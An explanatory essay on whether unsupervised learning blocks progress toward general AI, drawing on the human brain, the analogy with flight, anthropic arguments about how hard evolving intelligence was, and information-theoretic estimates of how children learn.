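# Is unsupervised learning a hard barrier to general AI? The argument from the human brain

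## The question and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from data what to do, instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Up to the mid-2010s, most of its commercial successes relied on data that people had labelled with the right answers. For example, people marked the photographs that had a dog in them, and the program learned to reproduce those labels. Children get far fewer labels. An adult says "dog" now and then, but nobody annotates everything a child sees, and children still learn to recognise dogs, talk about them and do many unrelated things. Learning from data without labels is called unsupervised learning. For decades engineers had no way to do it that worked as well as learning from labels, and this raised the worry that it might hold up general AI, meaning one system that can learn most of the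 tasks people can, without being redesigned for each.

The argument behind the worry has four steps:

1. People learn mostly without labels.
2. People become generally capable.
3. So powerful unsupervised learning is possible.
4. Engineers have no good method for it, so general AI may be far off.

Rocki (2016), in *Towards Machine Intelligence*, gave two reasons for the first step. One is that a newborn could hardly use labels, because it must first develop the ability to make sense of sights and sounds. The other is that no teacher supplies correct answers nearly fast enough to fill the brain. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and a life lasts roughly 10⁹ seconds, which leaves room to store about 10⁵ bits every second. Rocki inferred that most of what fills the brain must come in through the senses. However, this calculation estimates the brain's capacity,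 and a brain might leave much of that capacity unused.

Step 3 follows reasonably well from the first two, provided that learning without labels is what makes people capable. It is also mildly encouraging, since inventors rarely know in advance that what they are looking for exists. The problem is step 4, which moves from what engineers could not do at a certain date to a forecast, with nothing in the earlier steps to connect the two. To reach "far off", the argument must also assume that general AI requires unsupervised learning as good as a person's and that a method for it will take a long time to find.

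Neither addition is obvious. Graves and Clancy (2019) noted in *Unsupervised learning* that some scientists think training on a wide enough variety of tasks should produce general intelligence, even if people design every target and reward. A machine might also make up for poor learning with far more data than any child gets. Yann LeCun (2016), who then ran AI research at Facebook, pointed out in a lecture at the Collège de France that aeroplanes use the same principles of flight as birds but have no feathers and do not flap. The lack of a method today also doesn't show that one is far off, since every known method was missing until somebody found it. The "may" in step 4 protects the conclusion but also weakens it, because general AI may be far off whatever one thinks about labels.

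### Four ways to learn about dogs

Suppose a small girl and a computer program are both learning about dogs.

In supervised learning, the learner gets examples with the correct answers. A father points at a spaniel and tells his daughter "dog", and he corrects her when she calls a sheep a dog. A program guesses the label of a photograph and then compares its guess with the correct label. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, formally describes this as calculating the probability of the label given the features of the stimulus, or P(dog | picture). Graves and Clancy observe that a network that only has to produce a single label is liable to ignore whatever does not help it choose, such as the background of the photograph, even if it might be useful for another task.

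In unsupervised learning there is no teacher. The girl sits in a park and watches the animals go by, and she may notice, without hearing any names, that barking, wagging and chasing balls tend to go together. The program gets unlabeled photographs and has to find structure in them. It might sort them into clusters, or estimate P(picture), which is how likely each arrangement of pixels is to turn up. It could put nearly all the dogs in one cluster and still have no link between that cluster and the word "dog".

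Self-supervised learning is the form of unsupervised learning in which one part of the data serves as the answer to predict from the rest. A girl who sees a dog run behind a sofa expects it to come out at the other end. If a cat comes out instead, she can learn from her error without anyone pointing it out. Similarly, a program gets a photograph with the dog's head blanked out and fills in the missing pixels, or it gets "the dog buried its" and predicts the next word. *The illusion of unsupervised learning* (2020) argues that next-word prediction is supervised, because the data contain all the supervision the model needs. It also notes that clustering, the textbook case of unsupervised learning, depends on an expert's choice of how to represent the data. The point about next-word prediction is fair as a description of the mechanics, since training with a hidden word proceeds just as it would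 with a label. But the worry about general AI was that people cannot label the world, and hiding a word requires no labeling, so it makes sense to keep counting self-supervised learning as unsupervised.

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward based on what it did, and has to find out for itself what would have been better. The girl learns this way when the dog growls after she pulls its ear and leans against her after she strokes its back. The program learns this way when it steers a toy robot, gaining a point if the dog comes closer and losing one if the dog backs away.

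Children learn from both labeled and unlabeled examples, a combination that machine-learning researchers call semi-supervised learning. Medical Xpress (2018) reported a study co-written by Sandra Waxman of Northwestern University, in which infants who heard names for a few objects learned more from the unnamed ones that followed. So if a child sees dogs ten thousand times and hears the word "dog" ten times, those ten labels may contribute a good deal to what the child learns about dogs.

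### Networks, weights and the meanings of "feedback"

Nearly all the programs discussed here are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives from the layer below by a number, called the weight of that connection. It then adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the output. The network stores what it has learned in its weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) estimated that a typical system of the day had hundreds of millions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce it.

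Say the network sees a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, and its "dog" output is y = 0.3 when the target is t = 1. With a loss of L = ½(y − t)², the loss is 0.245. Its slope with respect to the output is y − t = −0.7, and the minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out what each weight contributed to the error. It carries that slope back through the layers by the chain rule of calculus until every weight w has a slope of its own, ∂L/∂w. Each weight then takes a small step in the opposite direction:

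w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The network goes through many small batches of examples in this way until the average loss stops falling.

The word "feedback" causes a lot of confusion at this point, because it has three meanings and people slide between them.

Feedback can mean connections from later units in a network back to earlier ones. If a fence hides half of a dog, the later units may already favour "dog", and their activity can help the earlier units identify a brown patch as an ear. Each guess changes the context for the next one, a loop that Rocki compares to solving a crossword.

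It can mean the error signals that change the weights, like the −0.7 above. These also travel backwards, but only during training. An ordinary feedforward network has no backward connections, and after training its signals run one way, from picture to answer.

It can also mean the response to an action, such as a growl, a wagging tail or a father's "no, that's a sheep".

A system can have any one of these without the others. A Stanford University lecture course therefore lists them separately when it describes the faults of standard vision networks as models of the brain: the networks need too many labels, rely on backpropagation, and lack recurrence and feedback connections.

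The question about unsupervised learning is where a useful error signal comes from when nobody supplies the right answer, and how it reaches the connections that should change. Backward connections matter because they are one way a brain might produce and deliver such signals. How the world responds to a child's actions matters mostly for deciding how unsupervised the child's learning is.

### What researchers thought was missing in the mid-2010s

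The four-step argument drew its force from events that began in 2012, when a deep network (one with many layers) almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand classes. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) credit the win partly to fast graphics processors and partly to Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, who had collected more than a million labelled images. Supervised deep learning then spread quickly through speech recognition and computer vision. Several of the people most responsible for it said over the next few years that the bigger problem was still unsolved.

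LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in their 2015 review that human and animal learning is "largely unsupervised", and that they expected unsupervised methods to matter far more in the longer term. They also noted that unsupervised methods had helped revive interest in deep networks around 2006, but that the success of purely supervised training had since overshadowed them.

Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, told David Beyer in a 2015 interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that supervised learning made sense to him because, with enough data, a low training error means a low error on new cases, which is the goal. He could not say what the goal of unsupervised learning is. The best test he could offer was an indirect one, which was to let a system watch a lot of YouTube videos, then train it to recognise objects and see whether the watching helped. He said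 that nobody had yet succeeded by that test, and that no important application gained much from unsupervised learning. He was still convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

The best-known image comes from LeCun, who compared intelligence to a cake in March 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol (Information Age, *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*). Unsupervised learning was the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He said researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, but not the cake. The proportions reflect how much information each kind of learning gets. A label that picks out one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits on average, which is about ten bits for a thousand categories. A win or a loss in a game carries about one bit, while a few seconds of video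 hold vastly more. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, January 2017) calls predictive or unsupervised learning "the missing link" between machines and common sense.

These researchers agreed about the gap but disagreed about how long it would last. In an early 2016 interview with Beyer, published in *Machines that dream*, Bengio said that truly autonomous unsupervised learning might take decades. Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016), a talk announcement from November of that year, described learning from raw, unlabelled data as the challenge of "the next several years". Some of this difference may come from how much each included in the term, since Bengio had in mind machines that behave like little scientists. Still, two leading experts agreed that the method was missing and gave very different time scales, so its absence alone did not determine their estimates.

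*What Neural Nets Really Are* quotes Hinton as saying in September 2017 that he suspected unsupervised learning "means getting rid of back-propagation". That guess has not held up so far, since engineers have used backpropagation to train networks on unlabelled text with great success. O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?* disputes the premise that people learn mostly without supervision.

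### Three strengths of barrier

Whether unsupervised learning was, or is, a barrier depends on what one means by the word.

A barrier could mean that machines cannot learn without labels even in principle, so no amount of money or talent would ever make it possible. Hardly anyone in this debate holds that view. LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Sutskever all took for granted that brains learn without labels.

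A barrier could also be a shortage of resources, where the method would work but needs more computing power or data than anyone expects to have soon. One can then forecast a date by estimating the shortfall and the rate of growth. LeCun did this in his Collège de France lecture. He thought computers were probably a factor of a million short of the brain's power, rather than the 10,000 one might suppose, and he equated a factor of a million with 30 years of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A million is about 20 doublings, at 18 months each, while 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or 20 years. An error of a factor of a hundred in the estimate therefore moves the date by only a decade, and heavier spending can bring the date forward. LeCun warned that Moore's law might not last that long, and that computing power alone was not enough because the principles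 of learning were still unknown.

That last remark describes a barrier that lasts only until somebody thinks of a way past it. There is no trend to extrapolate in this case, so any forecast of when that will happen has to span a wide range. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how long such things can take. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the method for detecting them 51 years later, in 1967, and the detection came after another 48 years, in 2015. Backpropagation is a more encouraging precedent, since several groups discovered it independently during the 1970s and 1980s.

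Someone can believe that AI is missing an idea and still expect fast progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he cites the human brain as proof that this core exists. He expects AI to become powerful very suddenly once somebody finds it. His first three steps are close to those of the old argument, but his fourth is nearly the opposite.

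Only the impossibility would by its nature be a hard barrier, meaning one that lasts for decades or forever regardless of effort. A shortage of resources is hard if the shortfall is huge and growth is slow, and a missing idea is hard if it stays missing for decades despite a serious search. It can be difficult to tell which kind one is facing. LeCun and colleagues recall that most researchers had given up on neural networks in the late 1990s. Many thought it infeasible to learn useful features in several stages with little prior knowledge. They also commonly believed that training by small steps would get stuck in poor solutions that no small change to the weights could improve, but this turned out to be rarely a problem with large networks.

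## What the human brain proves and what it leaves open

The human brain rules out the strongest kind of barrier, impossibility. It is made of ordinary matter and learns most of what people can learn, so no law of nature forbids a learner like it. It is harder to tell whether the brain's existence is also evidence of how long engineers will need to build one or how much they will have to spend. People have tried to answer this question by comparing AI with flight and by asking how hard it was for evolution to produce a brain.

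### Existence without a recipe

Mathematicians have two ways of proving that something exists. A constructive proof produces the thing or gives a procedure for producing it, while a non-constructive proof shows only that it must exist.

If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime and must have smaller factors, but the calculation does not reveal them. The constructive proof is 7 × 13 = 91, which is easy to find for a number this small. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can do the remainder test in moments, but no published method would let today's computers find the factors in a lifetime. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, either. So someone can be certain that the factors exist without knowing whether finding them is inherently hard or a fast method is still undiscovered.

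The brain falls somewhere between the two kinds of proof. Engineers can dissect a brain and record from it, but they have no procedure for building one out of different materials. They might get one by copying the brain without understanding it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would be AI. He adds that most neuroscientists seem to find published predictions of when this will happen overoptimistic.

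A working brain also puts upper limits on what general learning requires. It has fewer than 100 billion nerve cells, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. In twenty years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours of energy and has about 600 million seconds of experience, a good part of it asleep. A general learner therefore need not be larger, use more energy or have more experience than a twenty-year-old's brain, and it might need much less of each. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec supposed that physics allows equivalents of people that are vastly smaller and more efficient, and that evolution has not had the time or space to develop them.

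These limits hold for living tissue, and a silicon chip that did the same job might use far more power. Twenty years of experience are enough for a brain that starts with what its genes supply and grows up among people who can already talk, but they may not be enough for a blank network. Most importantly, the limits apply only to growing, running and teaching a design that already exists. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that design, and we can't tell from the finished brain how easily someone else could find it, or whether engineers who work in silicon are close.

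### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec thought the brain's existence should make engineers confident as well as hopeful. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and he took intelligent animals to be the same kind of evidence for intelligent machines.

He also thought computers still lacked the necessary power. He compared the problem to flight, which is extremely difficult with a weak, heavy engine, though with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second, while a PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds to apply just one. That made the computer about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought electronics could close a gap of about a millionfold in ten years.

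*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a set of notes from the same month, survives in a computer file under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The notes express doubt that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. They also object that a slow computer can do the same work as a fast one if it runs for longer. By Moravec's figures, the slow computer should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and a newer model in about nine hours. If power were all that was missing, somebody should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single photograph by letting the computer run that long.

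I think the objection refutes the claim that the methods already existed. But Moravec also argued that faster machines would let researchers test competing schemes and learn from the results, which partly answers the objection. A computer that takes two days to process each picture allows very few trials, so more computing power can help researchers find the missing idea.

The history of flight gives this some support. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* plots the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and finds that the first aeroplanes flew around the time engines matched bird muscle. It concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, while engine power determined the decade in which it happened. A stronger engine would not have lifted Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, but it would have made a workable design easier to find. The essay calls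 this weak evidence about AI. It is only one case, and the crucial quantity is much easier to identify afterwards. People who wanted to fly also knew what counted as success, whereas Sutskever in 2015 could not say what the goal of unsupervised learning was.

The comparison is more useful for extending LeCun's point about feathers and flapping, because aeroplanes also fly without a bird's efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares fliers by the mass they move times the distance they move it, per unit of energy. A wandering albatross achieves 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule and a Boeing 747-400 achieves 0.39 to 0.83, so the bird is roughly two to eight times as efficient. Measured by distance alone, a monarch butterfly goes at least 3,000 times as far on the same energy as the best machine in the comparison,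 a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. A 747 is useful despite its lower efficiency, and a machine that learns inefficiently could still become general.

The comparison with the human brain doesn't show when general AI will arrive. In October 1903 an American newspaper guessed that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Birds were just as good a proof that flight was possible in ancient Egypt as they were in 1902, so nobody could have known from birds alone whether a flying machine was thousands of years away or about to be built.

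### From evolution to engineers

A more ambitious argument starts from how the brain came about. Chalmers gives it two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He bases the second premise on the idea that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. One could object that evolution might have had supernatural help, gone through a history too complex to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who believes in a miracle or an extraordinary fluke then has to deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way, and the rest of the argument becomes easier to accept.

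Even Chalmers did not conclude from the argument that human-level AI was near. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

Moravec had stated the underlying principle more boldly in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), writing that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one is not an impossibly difficult task. Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, argues that if people usually search better than evolution does, the difficulty of evolving something is an upper bound on the difficulty of designing it. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are all hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilisation, which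 has theory and planning and does not search at random. But evolution has the advantages of huge populations and a great many generations, so how much faster people are may vary from problem to problem.

The most careful treatment is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, who split the argument into two versions. The argument from problem difficulty runs like this:

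1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level AI.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The third premise requires a reason for optimism about engineers that the argument itself does not provide. But if we are optimistic enough, we don't need the appeal to evolution, because sufficiently clever engineers could also solve problems that evolution did not solve.

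The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the general claim about engineers with a claim about genetic algorithms, programs that test a population of candidate designs, copy the better ones with random changes and repeat. The new premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to give such a program as much searching power as natural selection had in producing the human brain. If so, engineers could evolve intelligence again without understanding it.

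Both versions therefore rest on the premise that intelligence was non-hard for evolution. It sounds safe, because evolution did after all succeed.

### Why success does not reveal the odds

Intelligence like ours might evolve on 1 in 10 of the planets that have life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A universe with 10¹⁰⁰³ living planets would have 10¹⁰⁰² civilisations in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no one to observe that.

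This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman illustrates it with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would not expect to find bats on their planet, so the existence of bats is good evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. The same inference from the existence of people is suspect, because anyone making it must already have evolved, however hard that was.

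How much evidence remains depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. There are two leading answers.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the set of observers they count as comparable to themselves. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because one exists, one should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. In practice, each hypothesis H starts with an ordinary probability P(H), which one then multiplies by a different factor:

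SSA: P(H) × (observers in my situation ÷ all observers in my reference class)

SSA with SIA: P(H) × (observers in my situation)

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin. God tosses it and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them, who knows all this, finds that her room is among the first ten. On heads everyone would find that, and on tails only one person in a hundred would, so under SSA she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, before she saw her room number, she should have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number cancels that difference, so she should now think heads and tails equally likely.

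In the planets example, SSA gives the cautious result. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under either hypothesis 100% of them find that they evolved. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not change the probabilities by itself, and we have to look for other evidence.

SIA gives the opposite result. It favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10⁹⁹⁹, because that hypothesis has 10¹⁰⁰² civilisations and the hard one has 10³. Even if biologists found evidence that made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as likely as the easy one, applying SIA would still leave the easy hypothesis ahead by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁵.

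However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. People appeared some 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose very quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations, but perhaps fewer that appeared this late and saw no others. Advanced civilisations might also run computer simulations of people. A few such civilisations could then account for nearly all the observers like us, and adding more would change little. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but gives negligible probability to anything like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

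For someone who accepts SIA, the premise about evolution is therefore safe. But SIA draws very strong conclusions from very little evidence. If one gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like oneself, SIA raises that probability to 1. It would also settle how difficult it is for a brain to evolve, with almost no need for fossil evidence. That seems a weak basis for an engineering forecast, and people who share this doubt have to return to SSA and the details of life on Earth.

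### What octopuses and crows add

Under SSA, the selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, not that anything happened twice or in another branch of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

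The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and good memories, and they make some use of tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl, goes back to its lair and returns to try again several times, until it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork and pulls.

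Crows are closer relatives, and our last common ancestor with them lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec noted that birds do some of their most sophisticated learning with brain regions that mammals lack.

None of these animals has a teacher who supplies many labels. So either evolution found good ways of learning without labels several times, or the worm already had the essentials of one. Either would be encouraging, but the animals' shared ancestry also weakens the argument. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, which may have been a fluke, and all these animals inherited their nerve cells from that event. They compare this to eyes, which developed separately in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a shared ancestor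 already had.

There may have been luck in the shared environment too. If large-brained land animals could flourish only after an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, for example, then crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as people did.

The methods behind an octopus's intelligence also might not scale up to human level, just as a chess program can beat everyone at chess and be useless for anything else. As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence appeared only once, and a very hard step could lie between crows and people. But the first species to reach that level may prevent any others from reaching it, which would make the lack of a second example weaker evidence for a hard step. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times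 among our close relatives and that our species drove the others to extinction, although researchers still debate whether that happened to the Neanderthals.

### What the timing adds

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and, on the estimate Shulman and Bostrom use, will remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. Humans therefore appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the available time.

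The physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from a similar comparison in 1983. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet has, it should have appeared early on Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, since the two have no obvious connection. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer, so that it evolves on only a few planets, and probably late.

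The same reasoning limits how many long shots there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with a puzzle about locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The expected times range from a hundredth of an hour for the easiest to 100 hours for the hardest, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In a typical success, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, roughly a quarter to a third of an hour. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about that long, because we never hear about the attempts in which it took longer. We can therefore learn very little from the times about how hard a hard lock is, but we can learn something about how many hard locks there are, since many of them would have used up nearly the whole hour.

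A "hard step" is a necessary stage in evolution whose expected time is longer than a planet's habitable period. If a planet gets through n such steps in time, the chance that it finished them within the first fraction f of the period is about fⁿ. With f = 0.8, that is 80% for one step, 21% for seven, and about one in five billion for a hundred. So the record fits a few hard steps but not hundreds. The gaps between hard steps should also be long, usually hundreds of millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

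This is probably the most useful result for AI, because it means that the last stretch from ape to human was not a long series of very hard steps. One such step would still be consistent with the result, and the method cannot measure how hard it was. The method can also miss an evolutionary dead end. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that cannot scale up, and it fills every niche before a better kind appears. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but the history of those that did would look ordinary.

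Biologists and earth scientists have since disputed whether there were any hard steps. Mills and colleagues propose that early Earth lacked the conditions people needed, such as enough oxygen for complex animals, and that the environment took geological ages to change. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) keeps the hard steps but adds environmental delays to the mathematics, which lowers the best estimate of their number from between three and six to two or three. Watson's strongest candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend.

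An AI engineer can skip both of those, since computers run on electricity and have no cells. The important question for AI is whether any hard step concerned the brain. Experts' lists of hard steps suggest that one may have. Carter's original list had only two items, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development, and all eight lists that Mills and colleagues compare include the origin of our species. Mills and colleagues themselves doubt that it belongs there, because tool use, problem-solving and most of the other ingredients of human intelligence also occur in other animals. On balance I find their doubt persuasive for the basic abilities, but much less so for whatever allowed people to combine them into science and technology.

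### The cost of replaying evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if there is enough computing power to repeat the search. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate of how much this would take.

They begin with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, on the assumption that this is where the important insights for AI lie. The expensive part of artificial evolution is usually testing the candidates. For brains, that plausibly means simulating how each one develops, learns and behaves. So they count nerve cells:

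- There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Giving each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous to the smaller ones, makes 10²⁴.
- Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 10¹⁸, less than a ten-millionth of that.
- Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing means running everything 10⁹ times faster than life.
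- A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOPS. A realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million, and a still more detailed one 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together could be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than the simple one.

They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, sustained for a year. The upper figure follows from the inputs, since 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because even one operation per second for each neuron gives 10³⁴.

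The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently become ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take a century to reach 10³¹ FLOPS, about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴. Spending more money or running the program for longer would gain only a few factors of ten. A straightforward replay of evolution is therefore out of reach, even if this part of the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand.

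Engineers might need far less search than evolution did to produce intelligence, because natural selection is a wasteful way to look for it. It does not select for intelligence directly. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could avoid repeating known failures, give candidates gradually harder intelligence tests, and judge each one in much less time than an animal's lifetime.

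However, the estimate leaves out the computing needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Evolution took place in the real physical world. Simulating such a world in full detail would take an infeasible amount of computing, and using real robots in real time might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how simple the environment could be.

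They decline to say how much all the savings would come to, but suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 5 off their highest figure leaves 10³⁹ FLOPS, which is still absurdly large. Taking 25 off their lowest leaves a million FLOPS, which any phone exceeds. That range is too wide to support a forecast. If intelligence was hard for evolution to produce, the compute needed could be vastly higher, because we would have to simulate many planets to be reasonably sure of a success.

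All these figures are for searching through brain designs by trial and error. One brain's twenty years of learning involves about 10²¹ times less neural activity than the billion years of evolution in the estimate. Engineers who already had a suitable design, or could work one out from studying brains, would need an amount of computation closer to that of the single brain.

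## How much of human learning is unsupervised

The worry about general AI starts from the claim that people learn mostly without labels. If children owe most of their abilities to their genes or to correction by adults, human intelligence is weak evidence of what unsupervised learning can do. Calculations by Hinton and LeCun support the claim that people learn mostly without labels by comparing amounts of information. Neither calculation uses observations of children.

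### Too many synapses for the labels

Rocki's figures, 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds of life, are part of an argument that, according to LeCun, Hinton had been making since the late 1970s. *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016) reproduces Hinton's 2014 answers to Reddit users, in which he described the problem as a mismatch between parameters and data. A parameter is a number that a learner has to set, such as the strength of a synapse. A learner with more parameters than data can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about all other data.

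The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, illustrates the danger with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line, which has two parameters, fits these points and gives 10 as the next number. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five, can fit them too. For example, 2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and then 42. Replacing 4/3 with a different fraction changes the fifth number but not the first four, so the first four can't be used to tell which fraction is right.

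Rocki's 100,000 pieces of data a second, kept up for 32 years, would provide one piece for every synapse. Labels could supply only a small fraction of that. If a father named something every second, day and night, for those 32 years, choosing each name from a thousand words, each label would carry about ten bits. He would supply 10¹⁰ bits in all, a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold at one bit each. Like Rocki, Hinton concluded that the rest must come through the senses, among which he counted proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

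This shows where the information could come from if the brain needs that much, but Hinton also gave a reason to think it needs less. Nerve cells communicate in irregular pulses, and he suspects that this noise helps the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences. In *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, he explains that noise in a network's activity works much like averaging the answers of many different networks, which cancels out some of their mistakes. If a brain can manage with one piece of data for every thousand synapses, it needs 100 pieces a second. The tireless father still supplies only about a tenth of that, and real parents far less, so the argument still holds but is weaker.

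### The cake in bits

LeCun estimated how much information each layer of his cake provides per training example. He put a reward at a few bits, and only for some examples. He put a human-supplied label at 10 to 10,000 bits, depending on whether it is one category or a long list of numbers, and predicting the next frames of a video at millions. In *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019), he kept these figures from his 2017 slides but called the cake self-supervised instead of unsupervised.

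Suppose the girl from the earlier examples watches a dog run behind a sofa for two seconds. Even a poor recording of this, with 10 frames a second, 100 × 100 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 20 × 10,000 × 24 = 4.8 million bits. If her father says "dog", that label gives her about ten bits. The recording is about 480,000 times as large as the label.

Most of those bits, however, teach her nothing, because the sofa looks the same in every frame and the flicker of light on the wall is random. LeCun warns in his 2017 slides that the bits in unsupervised learning are "unreliable". If only one in 10,000 is useful, the clip still gives her 480 useful bits, 48 times as many as the name. But nobody knows the true fraction, so the proportions of the cake don't measure how much children learn in each way.

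A label may also be more useful than its size suggests. The clip contains many regularities, and the word "dog" picks out one that other people care about. Hinton's slides describe a network that first learns to reconstruct unlabelled images, then adjusts its features slightly using the "precious" labels. He says that most of the information in the finished weights comes from the images. But this is only one way of training a network, and a child might get a different share of information from labels.

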